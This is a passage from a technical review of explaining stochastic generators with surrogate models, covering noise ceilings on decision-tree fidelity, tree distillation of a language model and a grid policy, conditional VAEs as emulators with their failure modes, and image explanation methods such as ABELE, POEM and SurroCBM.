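The law of total variance separates the two cases. Let m(c) be the average of y over many runs at condition c. Then

Var(y) = Var(m(c)) + average of Var(y | c).

The first term is the variance of the averages across conditions. The second is the variance within each condition, averaged over conditions. In the three-switch example, y = 2·c1 + c2·c3 + z, the averages have variance 5 and the noise has variance 1, so the total is 6.

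The error of any tree t(c) splits in the same way:

average of (y − t(c))² = average of (m(c) − t(c))² + average of Var(y | c).

There is no cross term, because the deviations of y from m(c) average to zero at every condition. A better tree can reduce the first term to zero but cannot change the second. The highest R² that a tree of any size on the three switches can reach on single runs is therefore Var(m(c))/Var(y), which is 5/6 in the example.

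| Tree | Error against the averages | Noise | R² on single runs | R² on averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests c1 only | 1 | 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Tests all three switches | 0 | 1 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 1.00 |

The same tree has two fidelity figures, so a report should state which one it uses. Dividing the single-run figure by the ceiling gives the other (0.67/0.83 = 0.80). An analyst who saw only 0.83 for the complete tree might keep adding splits to find a pattern that does not exist.

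The ceiling depends on the range of conditions as well as on the generator. If the analyst studies only runs with c1 = +1, the conditions vary less and the variance of the averages falls to 1. The noise variance is still 1, so the ceiling drops to 1/2.

Predictions of labels have a similar limit. If a language model answers "yes" in 70 percent of runs under a given condition, no fixed prediction can match new runs under that condition more than 70 percent of the time. The highest possible match rate overall is found by averaging the share of the most frequent label in each condition. A tree can still predict the most frequent label correctly in every condition.

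The ceiling on how much a surrogate can explain can vary a lot between language models. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 for several models on a benchmark of programming tasks. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that lies between tasks rather than between repeated runs of the same task, so a predictor that sees only the task could explain at most 59 percent of the variance in single-run scores for one model and 95 percent for another. These figures apply to one benchmark and one temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens.

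### Separating error from noise with repeated runs

With a real generator, nobody knows m(c) or the noise in advance. Repeated runs at the same condition provide estimates of both. The analyst runs the system R times at each test condition and computes the mean ȳ(c) and the sample variance

s²(c) = [sum of (y − ȳ(c))² over the R runs] / (R − 1).

The average of s²(c) over the conditions estimates the noise. The tree plays no part in this calculation, so a bad tree cannot distort it. The tree's own error is then

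average of (ȳ(c) − t(c))² − (average of s²(c))/R.

The subtraction is necessary because a mean of R runs still contains noise. With ten runs at each of the eight settings, the average squared gap for the tree that tests only c1 is about 1.1, of which 0.1 is leftover noise and 1 is the tree's error. The complete tree has an average squared gap of about 0.1, which leaves no error after the subtraction. The runs must not have been used to fit the tree.

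*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance in language models' scores on test questions in the same way. It calls the variance between questions "data variance" and the variance between repeated answers to one question "prediction variance", and estimates both from several answers per question.

Repeating runs of the same condition helps to measure noise but is often an inefficient way to fit a tree of averages. Suppose a leaf covers many conditions whose averages have variance 1, the noise also has variance 1, and the analyst can make 100 runs. One run at each of 100 randomly chosen conditions estimates the leaf's average with a variance of (1 + 1)/100 = 0.02. Ten runs at each of ten randomly chosen conditions give a variance of 1/10 + 1/100 = 0.11. A sensible plan is to fit the tree on many conditions with one run each, and to repeat runs on a smaller test set.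 If the training data also contain repeats, all runs of a condition belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the test includes conditions that were used to fit the tree.

### Trees that organise what a generator produces

In *Towards Controllable Time Series Generation*, Bao, Ang and colleagues (2024) built a decision tree into a generator. Their system, CTS, starts from an existing time series, such as a record of air pollution, and produces a version of it under changed conditions. A VAE provides the encoder and decoder. The tree takes the conditions as input and stores average latent vectors in its leaves.

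For each request, the program groups the training examples by condition. It selects some groups close to the user's condition and some far from it, then takes from each group the examples whose latent vectors are nearest to that of the user's series. It fits a tree to this small sample by minimizing squared error. The program then finds the leaf for the new condition, adds random noise to that leaf's latent vector, and decodes the result. The noise has the spread that the encoder computed for the original series, so the tree does not show whether the new condition should make the output more or less variable.

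Bao and colleagues tested control with a classifier trained on real series. For conditions within the known range, they measured how often it recognised the requested condition in the generated series:

| Dataset | Linear regression | Random forest | Decision tree | Real held-out series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality, Guangzhou | 34.5% | 41.4% | 50.0% | 69.0% |
| Air quality, Shenzhen | 31.7% | 38.3% | 50.0% | 67.4% |
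| Boiler | 41.7% | 47.9% | 54.2% | 68.8% |

The tree gave the best control of the three methods, but these scores combine the effects of the tree, the decoder and the classifier, so they do not measure how well the tree predicts latent vectors.

A case study applied CTS to face images with eight conditions. The tree's first test was on gender, and the most important conditions included age, black hair, blonde hair, baldness and smiling. A person can follow a request's path through this tree. The leaf is harder to read, because it contains a latent vector (128 numbers in this image model) that a person can't interpret until the decoder turns it into a face. The noise ceiling applies here too, since many different faces share the same eight conditions. The tree also describes only the examples selected for one request, and each request produces its own tree.

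*Deep Concept Identification for Generative Design* (Tsumoto, Yaji and colleagues, 2024) used a decision tree to sort finished designs. The generator was topology optimisation, a procedure that places material so that a structure is stiff for its weight. It produced 209 bridge designs from 11 support arrangements and 19 limits on the amount of material. The designs varied because these settings did, since the procedure involves no random draws. A VAE that also performs clustering then divided the designs into five groups, which the researchers call concepts.

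The tree predicts a design's concept from four properties: its flexibility under load (f1), the volume of material (f2), the height of its centre of mass (f3) and the height of its supports (f4). Each test is a weighted sum of all four properties, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first test assigns a design to Concept 4 if

−8.36 − 0.87·f1 + 1.54·f2 + 6.58·f3 − 6.48·f4 ≥ 0.

An average design scores −8.36 and goes on to the next test. A design with its centre of mass one standard deviation above average and its supports one standard deviation below average scores 4.70, so the tree assigns it to Concept 4. Tsumoto and colleagues summarise the test as "material high up, supports low down". They chose weighted sums for the tests because an ordinary tree can split one concept across several leaves.

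The tree has four tests for five concepts, so a designer can read all of it in its translated form. It explains how the clustering model grouped the designs, not how the generator made them. All four inputs are properties of the finished bridge, so the tree does not show which settings would produce a given concept. The result also depends on the number of groups. The researchers tried three, five and seven, and chose five.

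### Trees that imitate varying decisions

In *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026) distilled a language model's decisions into a decision tree while the model was working. The model, GPT-6 Luna, supervised a simulated warehouse robot whose own controller sometimes got stuck. Every two seconds, the model could receive a report on the robot's situation and choose an action, such as planning a new route, waiting or calling a human.

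The tree's inputs are 13 features of the report, each divided into a few ranges, such as "stopped for at least 4 seconds". A new rule starts with only the first three features and the model's answer. If the model later gives a different answer to a report that the rule covers, the algorithm splits the rule at the first feature on which the two reports differ. The program uses a rule's answer once the model has confirmed the rule in two separate episodes, and calls the model when no such rule applies.

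This procedure treats a contradiction as a sign that the rule needs more detail, which is reasonable if the teacher is consistent. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to make the answers deterministic. Contradictions can still arise because the ranges discard some of the report and the prompt includes a changing record of past experience. If two reports match on all 13 features, the newer answer replaces the older one.

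That rule would work less well with a randomly sampled teacher. If the teacher chose one action in 70 percent of runs and another in 30 percent, the newest answer would be the more frequent action only 70 percent of the time, whereas the majority of 11 answers would be correct 92 percent of the time. To limit such errors, the program stops using a path of the tree after three contradictions and sends that path's reports back to the model.

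The method also deliberately departs from imitation. After each episode, the program replays the simulation without a given intervention to test whether it was needed. One early rule made the robot wait whenever a moving obstacle, such as a pedestrian, was ahead. The robot usually started moving again, so the rule looked successful. Replays showed that ten of these waits had been unnecessary or harmful, and the program stopped using the rule.

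After 200 training layouts, the trees had about 30 rules. Ceder and colleagues then ran them without the language model on 20 new layouts in which the controller alone always failed. In three repetitions, the trees handled 18, 19 and 18 layouts correctly, compared with 16, 15 and 18 for the language model and 18 for rules written by hand. A person can print and check such a tree, and its thresholds are easy to understand. But these scores measure success at the task, and a tree that outperforms the language model it learned from partly corrects that model's behaviour rather than explaining it.

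In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) fitted a tree to a system that chose its answers at random. The system didn't generate content; it was a neural policy for controlling a simulated power grid with 14 substations. It assigned probabilities to 219 possible switching actions. The tree's inputs were the policy's observations, including the load on each line and the current arrangement of connections.

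The researchers collected states in which at least one line exceeded 85 percent of its capacity. For each state they stored three actions sampled from the policy, so identical inputs could have different labels. They fitted a decision tree with at most 100 leaves and a random forest of 100 trees, then compared the predictions of both with the policy's most probable actions in test states.

| Model | Size | Matches first choice | Within top three | Within top five |
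|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Depth 18, 100 leaves | 78.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Random forest | 190,628 nodes in total | 63.3% | 93.8% | 94.7% |

The policy's first choice in a given state is fixed, so noise does not limit these scores. The tree disagrees with the policy in 21.7 percent of states, and these disagreements are the tree's own errors, although contradictory training labels may have contributed to them.

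The forest's lower score is surprising, because forests usually fit better than single trees. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the forest smoothed over the inconsistent labels, while the small tree learned the dominant actions. A related possibility is that the forest's trees, which averaged 954 leaves each, fitted chance draws in individual states, whereas the 100-leaf limit made the single tree group many states together and predict their most frequent action. The study did not test either explanation. Fitting a forest with the same leaf limit would help distinguish them.

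Sampling labels was also avoidable, because the policy's probabilities were available. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers more commonly train an imitator of a random policy to match its whole distribution over actions. They do this by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a system with probabilities p(a) and an imitator with probabilities q(a) is

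sum over actions a of p(a)·log(p(a)/q(a)).

Training a tree on the policy's probabilities instead of sampled actions removes the sampling noise from the labels. The best distribution to store in a leaf is then the average of those probabilities over the states that reach it. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend comparing the two approaches. Training on probabilities is also possible for a language model that answers with a single token, if its probabilities are available, but for the brightness of an image or the tone of a long text, the analyst normally has to sample.

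A person can inspect the single tree, though its paths contain up to 18 tests, while the forest is far too large to read. The tree's first tests check which parts of the grid are connected to which busbar, a junction inside a substation. One leaf covers 89.6 percent of the samples and always predicts the same action. If the test states resemble those samples, always choosing this action would match the policy's first choice in at least 68 percent of states, so the other 99 leaves add at most about 10 percentage points.

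The tree also relied on different information from the policy. When the researchers shuffled the inputs one at a time, they found that the policy depended mainly on the loads on the lines and the tree mainly on how the grid was connected. The tree controlled the grid better than the policy did. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the policy. An operator could use the tree's rules to run the simulated grid, but would be wrong to treat them as an explanation of the policy's actions.

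## The conditional variational autoencoder as a stand-in for a complex system

When a system is slow to run, an analyst can train a fast copy on a limited number of its runs and explain the copy instead. A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) is a natural candidate because its latent variable lets it return different outputs for the same condition, as a generator does.

### Encoder, decoder and training objective

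A CVAE learns from recorded pairs of a condition c and an output x. Training repeats four steps for each pair:

1. The encoder receives x and c and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent variable.
2. The program draws z = μ + σ·ε, where ε is a fresh standard normal number.
3. The decoder receives z and c and returns a reconstruction x̂.
4. The program computes a loss and adjusts both networks slightly to reduce it.

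Because all the randomness is in ε, the program can calculate how a small change in μ or σ would change the loss. After training, generation uses only the decoder, with z drawn from a standard normal distribution.

The loss for one pair is

L = E_q[−log p(x | z, c)] + KL(q(z | x, c) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z | x, c) is the encoder's distribution over z, p(x | z, c) is the decoder's distribution over outputs, and p(z) is the standard normal. E_q is the average over draws of z from q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section.

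Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015), in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*, introduced the CVAE and derived this kind of loss from the probability that the model gives to the recorded output:

log p(x | c) = −L + KL(q(z | x, c) ‖ p(z | x, c)).

The last term cannot be negative, so log p(x | c) is at least −L. Training would ideally maximise log p(x | c), but that requires averaging over every possible z, so training reduces L instead, which raises a lower bound on log p(x | c).

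The first part of L is the reconstruction term. If the decoder's distribution is a bell curve around x̂ with a fixed variance v, this term is the average of ‖x − x̂‖²/(2v) plus a constant. A smaller v therefore puts more weight on accurate reconstruction. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler term, penalises the encoder for departing from the standard normal. *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) gives its value for one latent variable as

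½·(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

The Kullback–Leibler term is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 0.82 when μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. It conflicts with the reconstruction part of the loss because it is lowest when z contains no information about the example, and accurate reconstruction requires a z that identifies the example.

Generation also depends on the Kullback–Leibler term. Without it, the encoder could place the training examples far from where draws from the standard normal fall. Yang and Perdikaris (2019), in *Conditional deep surrogate models for stochastic, high-dimensional, and multi-fidelity systems*, attribute poor samples to draws from regions where the decoder was not trained.

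Since the decoder receives c directly, z only has to encode the variation that c does not determine. *VCNet* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with handwritten digits. If c is the digit, z can represent the handwriting style, and changing c while keeping z fixed gives a different digit in a similar style.

Sohn and colleagues tested their model by using one quarter of a digit image as the condition and generating the other three quarters. An ordinary network, which gives a single answer for each condition, often produced blurred digits. The CVAE produced more realistic digits that varied between draws, and it sometimes completed the same quarter as a 3 in one draw and a 5 in another. Its average negative log-likelihood on test images (lower is better) was 63.9, compared with 99.8 for the ordinary network. When the condition was three quarters of the image, the gap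 narrowed to 21.0 against 26.0, so the latent variable helped most when the condition left a lot undecided.

They also pointed out that the decoder has an easier task during training than during generation, because the encoder receives the answer x only during training. Giving the Kullback–Leibler term more weight did not help in their experiments, so they proposed adding a second training objective in which z is drawn the same way as during generation.

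### Training on another system's runs

To copy a generator G, the analyst runs it on many conditions and trains the CVAE on the resulting pairs of c and x. If the explanation concerns only a summary output y, such as brightness, the analyst can train on pairs of c and y, which requires a much smaller network. Yang and Perdikaris trained conditional generative models on recorded runs of stochastic systems in this way, although they replaced the standard CVAE loss with one that uses a discriminator. They point out that ordinary regression with added noise is a special case of such a model. In the general model, z enters the network along with c, so the spread and shape of the outputs can also depend on the condition.

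The copy is trained to match only the distribution of outputs at each condition, so its z need not correspond to the system's. A good copy can therefore estimate how often a prompt gives a dark picture, but not what a particular run would have produced with another prompt.

A trained copy usually produces an output in a fraction of a second. It is also differentiable, so a program can calculate how the output responds to a small change in any input, whereas for many simulators the analyst has to estimate this from repeated runs. The analyst can also inspect every number inside the copy, including z, which is impossible for a generator behind a web interface. But the copy still has too many weights for a person to read. In the bridge study described below, the encoder and decoder each have about 328,000 between their hidden layers alone.

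### The pedestrian-bridge study

*Design Space Exploration and Explanation via Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, from ETH Zurich, copied an engineering simulator that calculated the performance of designs for a planned pedestrian bridge in St. Gallen, Switzerland. The bridge would run from a parking garage across a busy street and through a park to a church. The city had fixed the two ends, the width of 2.5 metres and the clearance above the street.

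Here x is the bridge design, y is the performance the simulator computes for it, and c is the performance a designer requests. Six numbers describe a design: the height and thickness of the girder, the number and size of the piers, and two parameters for the curve of the bridge. The performance measures include cost, structural safety, vibration behaviour, and whether the bridge avoids the trees.

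The researchers chose 18,000 designs by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equal slices and samples every slice. The girder height varied tenfold and the number of piers ranged from two to eight. They calculated the structural measures with finite-element software, which splits a structure into small pieces to compute forces and movements. A batch of 600 designs took about 55 minutes, so the full set would take more than 27 hours. Costs came from a simpler calculation, which *End-to-End Parametric Workflow for Bridge Design with Automated Cost Analysis* (Wiederer, Hoeng and colleagues, 2025) describes as material volumes multiplied by unit prices.

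The network differs from a standard CVAE because the researchers wanted it to work in both directions, from design to performance and from performance to design. Its encoder receives only the design and outputs the latent variable z and a prediction ŷ of the performance. The decoder reconstructs the design from z and the performance. During training, the decoder receives the simulator's y instead of ŷ, because some performance measures are categories and a predicted category can be a fractional value that no designer would request.

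The training loss has four parts:

L = 1·(design error) + 10·(performance error) + 0.1·(Kullback–Leibler term) + 0.01·(decorrelation term).

The design error compares x with x̂, and the performance error compares y with ŷ. Both are mean squared errors for continuous quantities and cross-entropies, a standard loss for predicted probabilities, for categories. The decorrelation term is

average over all i and j of Cov(y_i, z_j)²,

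where y_i is one performance measure and z_j is one latent variable. It discourages the encoder from storing performance in z. Without it, a draw of z might imply an expensive bridge while the designer was requesting a cheap one.

The researchers used 70 percent of the designs for training, 10 percent to decide when to stop training, and 20 percent for testing. On the test designs, most predictions for the four performance measures shown were close to the simulator's values, though some measures had more scatter than others.

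They limited z to two numbers so that people could view the whole latent space in a two-dimensional plot. By colouring each design by cost, they could check for leftover patterns and increase the weight of the decorrelation term if they found any. *A newcomer's guide to deep learning for inverse design in nano-photonics* (2023) notes that CVAEs often work with few latent variables, which also lets a user search systematically for different designs that meet the same request.

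The designer sets the requested performance c, and the decoder combines it with a latent vector z to propose a bridge. The encoder then predicts the proposed design's performance, which the designer can compare with the request. The comparison is useful as a warning, but it is not an independent test because the encoder and decoder learned from the same data in the same training run.

The sensitivity analysis uses the encoder to calculate the derivative ∂ŷ/∂x_j for each design feature x_j, which is the rate at which the predicted cost changes as that feature changes. The researchers did this first for one bridge chosen by the user. A positive derivative for girder height means that a slightly lower girder should make that bridge cheaper. For the number of piers, the derivative is only a rough guide because that number must be whole.

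They then repeated the calculation for 100 bridges generated at random around the chosen one, to see whether the pattern held more widely. Cost rose clearly with the height and thickness of the girder. The parameters for the curve had a smaller effect, because they change the length of the bridge. The researchers coloured each point by its bridge's cost, so that a designer could see whether different features mattered for cheap and expensive bridges.

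An engineer would expect these results, since a bigger girder uses more concrete and the simulator based costs on material. They are good evidence that the encoder learned the cost formula, but an analyst could have found the same relation from the formula. Sensitivities would be more informative for the structural measures, where no short formula exists, but they would also be harder to check. In both cases, sensitivities describe how performance depends on the design but do not explain why the decoder proposes one design over another for a given request.

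According to the paper, fifteen researchers and practitioners tried the tool and found it intuitive and efficient. Their feedback suggests that the tool is usable but does not establish that its sensitivities match the simulator's.

### How the copy can fail

The decoder may learn to ignore z, a failure called posterior collapse. In the extreme case, z contains no information about the data (*λ-VAE*, 2026). Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derived an approximate rule for an ordinary VAE with bell-curve distributions. Collapse occurs if the decoder variance v exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the data vary most. In a test on synthetic data where this eigenvalue was 1, the Kullback–Leibler term fell to zero once v reached 1. The collapsed decoder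 returns the average of the data for every z.

*Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2023) proves that the correlation between condition and output helps determine how many latent variables collapse in linear CVAEs. Its experiments suggest that this also holds for non-linear networks. A CVAE can correctly ignore z if the condition fully determines the output, but if the system is random, a CVAE that ignores z will wrongly predict the same output on every run for a given condition.

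Partial loss of variation is easier to overlook. In the three-switch example, y = 2·c1 + c2·c3 + z, the noise has variance 1 at every setting. If a CVAE fits this system perfectly with v = 0.5, the decoder's bell curve accounts for half of the noise variance, so x̂ has a variance of only 0.5 at each setting. An analyst who treats x̂ as the output would attribute 0.5/5.5, or 9 percent, of the total variance to noise, when the true share is 1/6, or 17 percent. Adding random noise with variance v to each x̂ corrects this.

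Blurring has a related cause. Li and colleagues show that under squared error the best decoder output for a given z is a weighted average of the training examples,

x̂(z) = average of [x·q(z | x)] / average of q(z | x),

where the weight q(z | x) is high for examples that the encoder places near z. In a CVAE, the average covers examples with similar conditions. If a two-pier bridge and an eight-pier bridge share the same z and the same condition, the decoder may propose five piers, even if that bridge performs worse than both. Averaging also distorts many summary outputs. If half of a generator's pictures are black and half are white, a blurred copy returns grey ones. Their average brightness is correct, but the estimated share of dark pictures is zero when it should be one half.

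Another failure occurs when z reveals the condition. Suppose that all cat pictures have z above 0 and all dog pictures have z below 0. Taken together, the values of z can still follow a standard normal exactly. But the decoder has never trained on "cat" with a negative z, and half of all draws at generation will be negative. Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026), in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, analyse this problem for a related type of model. Applied to a CVAE, two terms of their formula remain:

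average over c of KL(q(z | c) ‖ p(z)) = I(z; c) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The left side measures how far the z values that the decoder trained on for each condition differ from those it receives during generation. I(z; c) is the mutual information, or how much z reveals about c. The last term measures how far the z values, pooled across conditions, differ from the standard normal. Checking only that term misses the cat-and-dog problem.

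The failure occurred in an autoencoder with separate latent variables for an image's class and style. With handwritten digits, the style variables closely matched a standard normal distribution overall, yet a simple linear classifier could identify the digit from them every time. When the program drew the style at random, an independent classifier recognised the requested digit in only 16 percent of the generated images. Drawing from a separate style distribution for each digit raised this to 97 percent without retraining. The same repair reached only 41 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

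A standard CVAE has some protection against this leakage. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) explains that when the decoder already receives c, removing information about c from z does not harm the reconstruction, so the pressure to compress z tends to remove it. *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes a stronger remedy that trains an extra network to predict the condition from z and trains the encoder to prevent this. The decorrelation term in the bridge study is weaker because covariance detects only linear relations. If z is standard normal and the performance equals z², their covariance is zero even though z determines the performance.

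A copy can also receive requests unlike anything in its training data. A designer might ask for a bridge that is both very cheap and very stiff, and the decoder will return a design even if no such bridge exists. Saves and colleagues warn that explanation methods can cause the same problem, because many change inputs separately, creating combinations that never occur. The resulting explanation may describe the copy's extrapolation errors.

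A request to a CVAE can go wrong even when the target is well within the range of the training data. In *Generative Inverse Design*, Zamrai and Mohd Yusof (2025) trained a CVAE on 1,503 wind-tunnel measurements of aerofoil noise. They requested designs with a noise level of 115.08 decibels, which is quieter than 90 percent of the training data. Of the 256 designs generated, 241 kept every feature within or close to its original range. They could not test these designs physically, so they estimated the noise with a second neural network. The estimates averaged 99.74 decibels, and the lowest was 74.83, far below anything in the data.

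The paper presents this as a success because 77 percent of the designs had lower estimates than the best design from an earlier search. But that design's true level was 103.38 decibels, so designs that met the request would have been louder. Either the CVAE missed its target by a wide margin or the second network's estimates were wrong. The second network estimated the earlier design at 108.81 decibels, an error of more than 5 decibels. Only new measurements or simulations could determine how much each network contributed to the mismatch.

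### How errors add across two approximations

An explanation computed on a copy involves two approximations: the copy imitates the system, and the explanation simplifies the copy. Suppose that the copy's root-mean-square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared difference) against the system is 0.3, and that a tree's RMSE against the copy is 0.2. If both figures refer to the same inputs, then

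RMSE(tree, system) ≤ RMSE(tree, copy) + RMSE(copy, system) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

A test against the copy alone reports 0.2. The actual error depends on how the two sets of errors are related:

| Relation between the errors | Tree's RMSE against the system |
|---|---|
| Same direction, in fixed proportion | 0.50 |
| Average product of zero | 0.36 |
| Opposite directions, in fixed proportion | 0.10 |

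The last case is possible because a simple tree may leave out some of the copy's mistakes and so match the system more closely than the copy does. The analyst cannot tell which case applies without running the system. The limit of 0.5 also does not hold if the two figures come from different inputs, such as typical prompts for the copy and random combinations of words for the tree.

The three-switch example shows how misleading a test against the copy can be. Suppose the copy has learned the effect of c1 but missed the interaction, so it predicts an average output of 2·c1. The two-leaf tree that a greedy algorithm can produce, which tests only c1, has an RMSE of 0 against this copy but 1 against the system's true averages.

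Errors in derivatives can be much larger than errors in predictions. If a copy differs from the system by 0.01·sin(100·u), where u is an input, its predictions are never wrong by more than 0.01, but its derivative with respect to u can be wrong by 1. Accurate cost predictions on the test bridges therefore do not guarantee accurate cost sensitivities.

Low prediction error also does not show which inputs matter, because two emulators can be equally accurate and still rely on different inputs, as Saves and colleagues stress. In a study of a hybrid-electric aircraft, they trained an emulator on 300 simulator runs and measured an error of 1.42 percent on another 700. They then retrained it on 100 random subsamples of the 300 runs and recalculated the importance of each input. The spread in these importance values shows how much the explanation depends on the particular training runs, but it does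 not reveal a mistake that all the retrained emulators share.

The most direct check is to compare the explanation with runs of the original system that were not used to build the copy or the tree. The bridge researchers already had 3,600 test designs with the simulator's results. If someone fitted a tree to the encoder's predictions, they could use these designs to measure the tree's error against the simulator directly, without adding the encoder's error against the simulator to the tree's error against the encoder.

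## Pairing an autoencoder with a decision tree

A decision tree is only as readable as its tests. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a reader learns nothing about the picture from a test such as "number 40,112 is above 0.3". Shifting the subject slightly to the left could also change the test's result. A tree that tests which token is at each position in a text has a similar problem, because inserting one word changes the position of every later token.

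An autoencoder can supply better inputs for the tree. Its encoder compresses a picture into a few latent variables, so a tree over them can be small. Its decoder turns any combination of latent values back into a picture, so the analyst can show what lies on each side of one of the tree's tests. The two best-developed methods of this kind, ABELE and SurroCBM, explain classifiers rather than generators, but the same idea applies to generators.

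### How ABELE explains an image classifier

ABELE, which Guidotti and colleagues introduced in their paper on image exemplars, is a version of LORE that alters latent variables instead of the original inputs. It uses an adversarial autoencoder, which has an encoder, a decoder and a discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's latent vectors from draws from a chosen distribution, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. To explain one classified image, the program takes these steps:

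1. The encoder converts the image into a latent vector z.
2. A genetic algorithm generates neighbouring latent vectors, aiming for some that keep the image's label and some that change it.
3. The discriminator scores each neighbour between 0 and 1, and the program discards those below 0.5 as implausible.
4. The decoder turns the remaining neighbours into images.
5. The classifier labels these images.
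6. A decision tree learns to predict the labels from the latent vectors.
7. The program draws new latent vectors that pass the tests on z's own path and decodes them into "exemplars", images with the same label. It makes "counterexemplars" in the same way from the paths that lead to another label and contradict the fewest tests on z's path.

The program also compares the original image with the exemplars, pixel by pixel, and maps the median difference. Areas with little difference are those the exemplars share with the original.

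In one example, the classifier had labelled a handwritten digit as a nine. Some exemplars looked almost like a four, but all had a loop closed at the top. The classifier labelled one counterexemplar, with a gap in the loop, as a four and another, with a thinner lower part, as a seven. A viewer can learn these differences from the pictures without reading the latent rule.

Guidotti and colleagues tested ABELE by explaining a random forest and a neural network on each of three datasets, which contained handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. ABELE's trees matched the random forests more closely than LIME's linear models did, while LIME was slightly more faithful to the neural networks. ABELE's fidelity varied less from image to image for both types of model. Like LORE's general fidelity scores, these figures measure fidelity on the points used to fit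 each tree.

The researchers measured stability by adding noise to an image and dividing the change in the explanation's pixel map by the change in the image. The table gives the largest ratio for each image, averaged over images, for the neural networks. Lower values indicate more stable explanations. The gradient map is a simple method that uses the classifier's derivatives.

| Dataset | Latent variables | Reconstruction error, training images | Reconstruction error, test images | ABELE | LIME | Gradient map |
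|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 39.80 | 43.64 | 0.380 | 1.485 | 0.393 |
| Clothing | 8 | 27.41 | 30.15 | 0.455 | 1.616 | 0.415 |
| Photographs | 16 | 20.26 | 45.12 | 0.575 | 1.898 | 0.468 |

ABELE was far more stable than LIME and about as stable as the gradient map, which needs access to the network's internals.

The reconstruction errors are a greater concern. They are root-mean-square differences per pixel, apparently on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a reconstructed test photograph was off by about 18 percent of the full range. The error was also more than twice as large on test photographs as on training photographs, so the autoencoder had partly memorised its training set.

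The tree learns only from the classifier's labels for decoded images. If the classifier labels the original photograph "cat" and its blurred reconstruction "dog", the tree describes the classifier's behaviour around the "dog" decision instead of the "cat" decision it was meant to explain. The fidelity score cannot detect this mismatch because it is also computed on decoded images. An analyst can check for it by comparing the classifier's labels for the original and the reconstruction. The discriminator does not replace this check because its input is only latent vectors, not decoded images.

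Guidotti and colleagues tested the examples on a program instead of on people. The program gives each new image the label of its nearest example. With up to four examples, ABELE's were more useful to the program than those from two methods that select existing images. With more examples, one of the selection methods did better.

### Computing the explanations in advance

ABELE takes several minutes to explain each image. *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (Russo, Metta and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster successor, POEM, which runs ABELE on a large set of images in advance and stores the latent vector, neighbourhood and tree for each one.

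When a new image arrives, the program encodes it and searches the stored cases, starting with the nearest. It uses the first case that meets three conditions: the classifier gives both images the same label, the new latent vector lies inside the stored neighbourhood, and both vectors follow the same path through the stored tree. If no case qualifies, the program runs ABELE and stores the result.

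With 5,000 stored explanations, the results for neural network classifiers were:

| Images | Classes | Stored case found | Average time, POEM | Average time, ABELE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 95.8% | 15 s | 230 s |
| Clothing | 10 | 99.4% | 13 s | 282 s |
| Letters | 26 | 72.2% | 51 s | 299 s |

Results were worse for the letters because the same store had to cover 26 classes, with an average of fewer than 200 cases each. The times also exclude preparation, which would take about 13 days on one machine computing 5,000 explanations in sequence at 230 seconds each.

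POEM also changes how the program makes its examples. For exemplars, it draws latent vectors that satisfy the rule, keeps those whose images receive the right label, and shows the ones farthest from the original, so the viewer sees how much an image can change without changing its label. For a counterexemplar, the program takes the latent variables that must change and moves them just past their thresholds, then further in steps of 0.04, until the classifier's label changes. If 40 steps are not enough, it drops the rule. Every counterexemplar shown has therefore passed a check against the classifier, which LORE's counterfactual rules still need.

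The plausibility filter remains weak. Russo and colleagues set the discriminator threshold at 0.35, but the median score for real digits was 0.310, so more than half of the real digits would fail.

POEM's explanations are described as highly stable by design, since the same image always leads to the same stored tree. This makes the output repeatable, but the trees still depend on chance, so a second analyst who built a new store from fresh samples might get different rules.

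### SurroCBM: training the latent variables and the trees together

ABELE's autoencoder learns to compress images without any information about the classifier, so its latent variables may not match the distinctions that the classifier makes. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SurroCBM*, trained the encoder, the decoder and the trees together. Their method explains several classifiers of the same images at once, with a shared set of latent variables, which they call concepts. The loss has three parts:

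L = L_data + λ₁·L_fidelity + λ₂·L_explanation.

L_data is the usual loss of a variational autoencoder. L_fidelity measures the distance between the trees' answers and the classifiers' answers. The third part is

L_explanation = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z_1)·q(z_2)·…) + λ₃·(sum of all m_jk²) + λ₄·C.

The first term is zero when the latent variables are statistically independent, so it discourages the encoder from spreading one property over several variables. C measures the complexity of the trees, and the weights λ set the importance of each part.

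The numbers m_jk form a mask. The tree for classifier k receives latent variable j if m_jk is 1 and a zero if m_jk is 0. Each 1 adds to the loss, so training keeps a variable only if it improves the match enough to offset that increase. The trees are soft trees whose tests use weighted sums of the selected variables.

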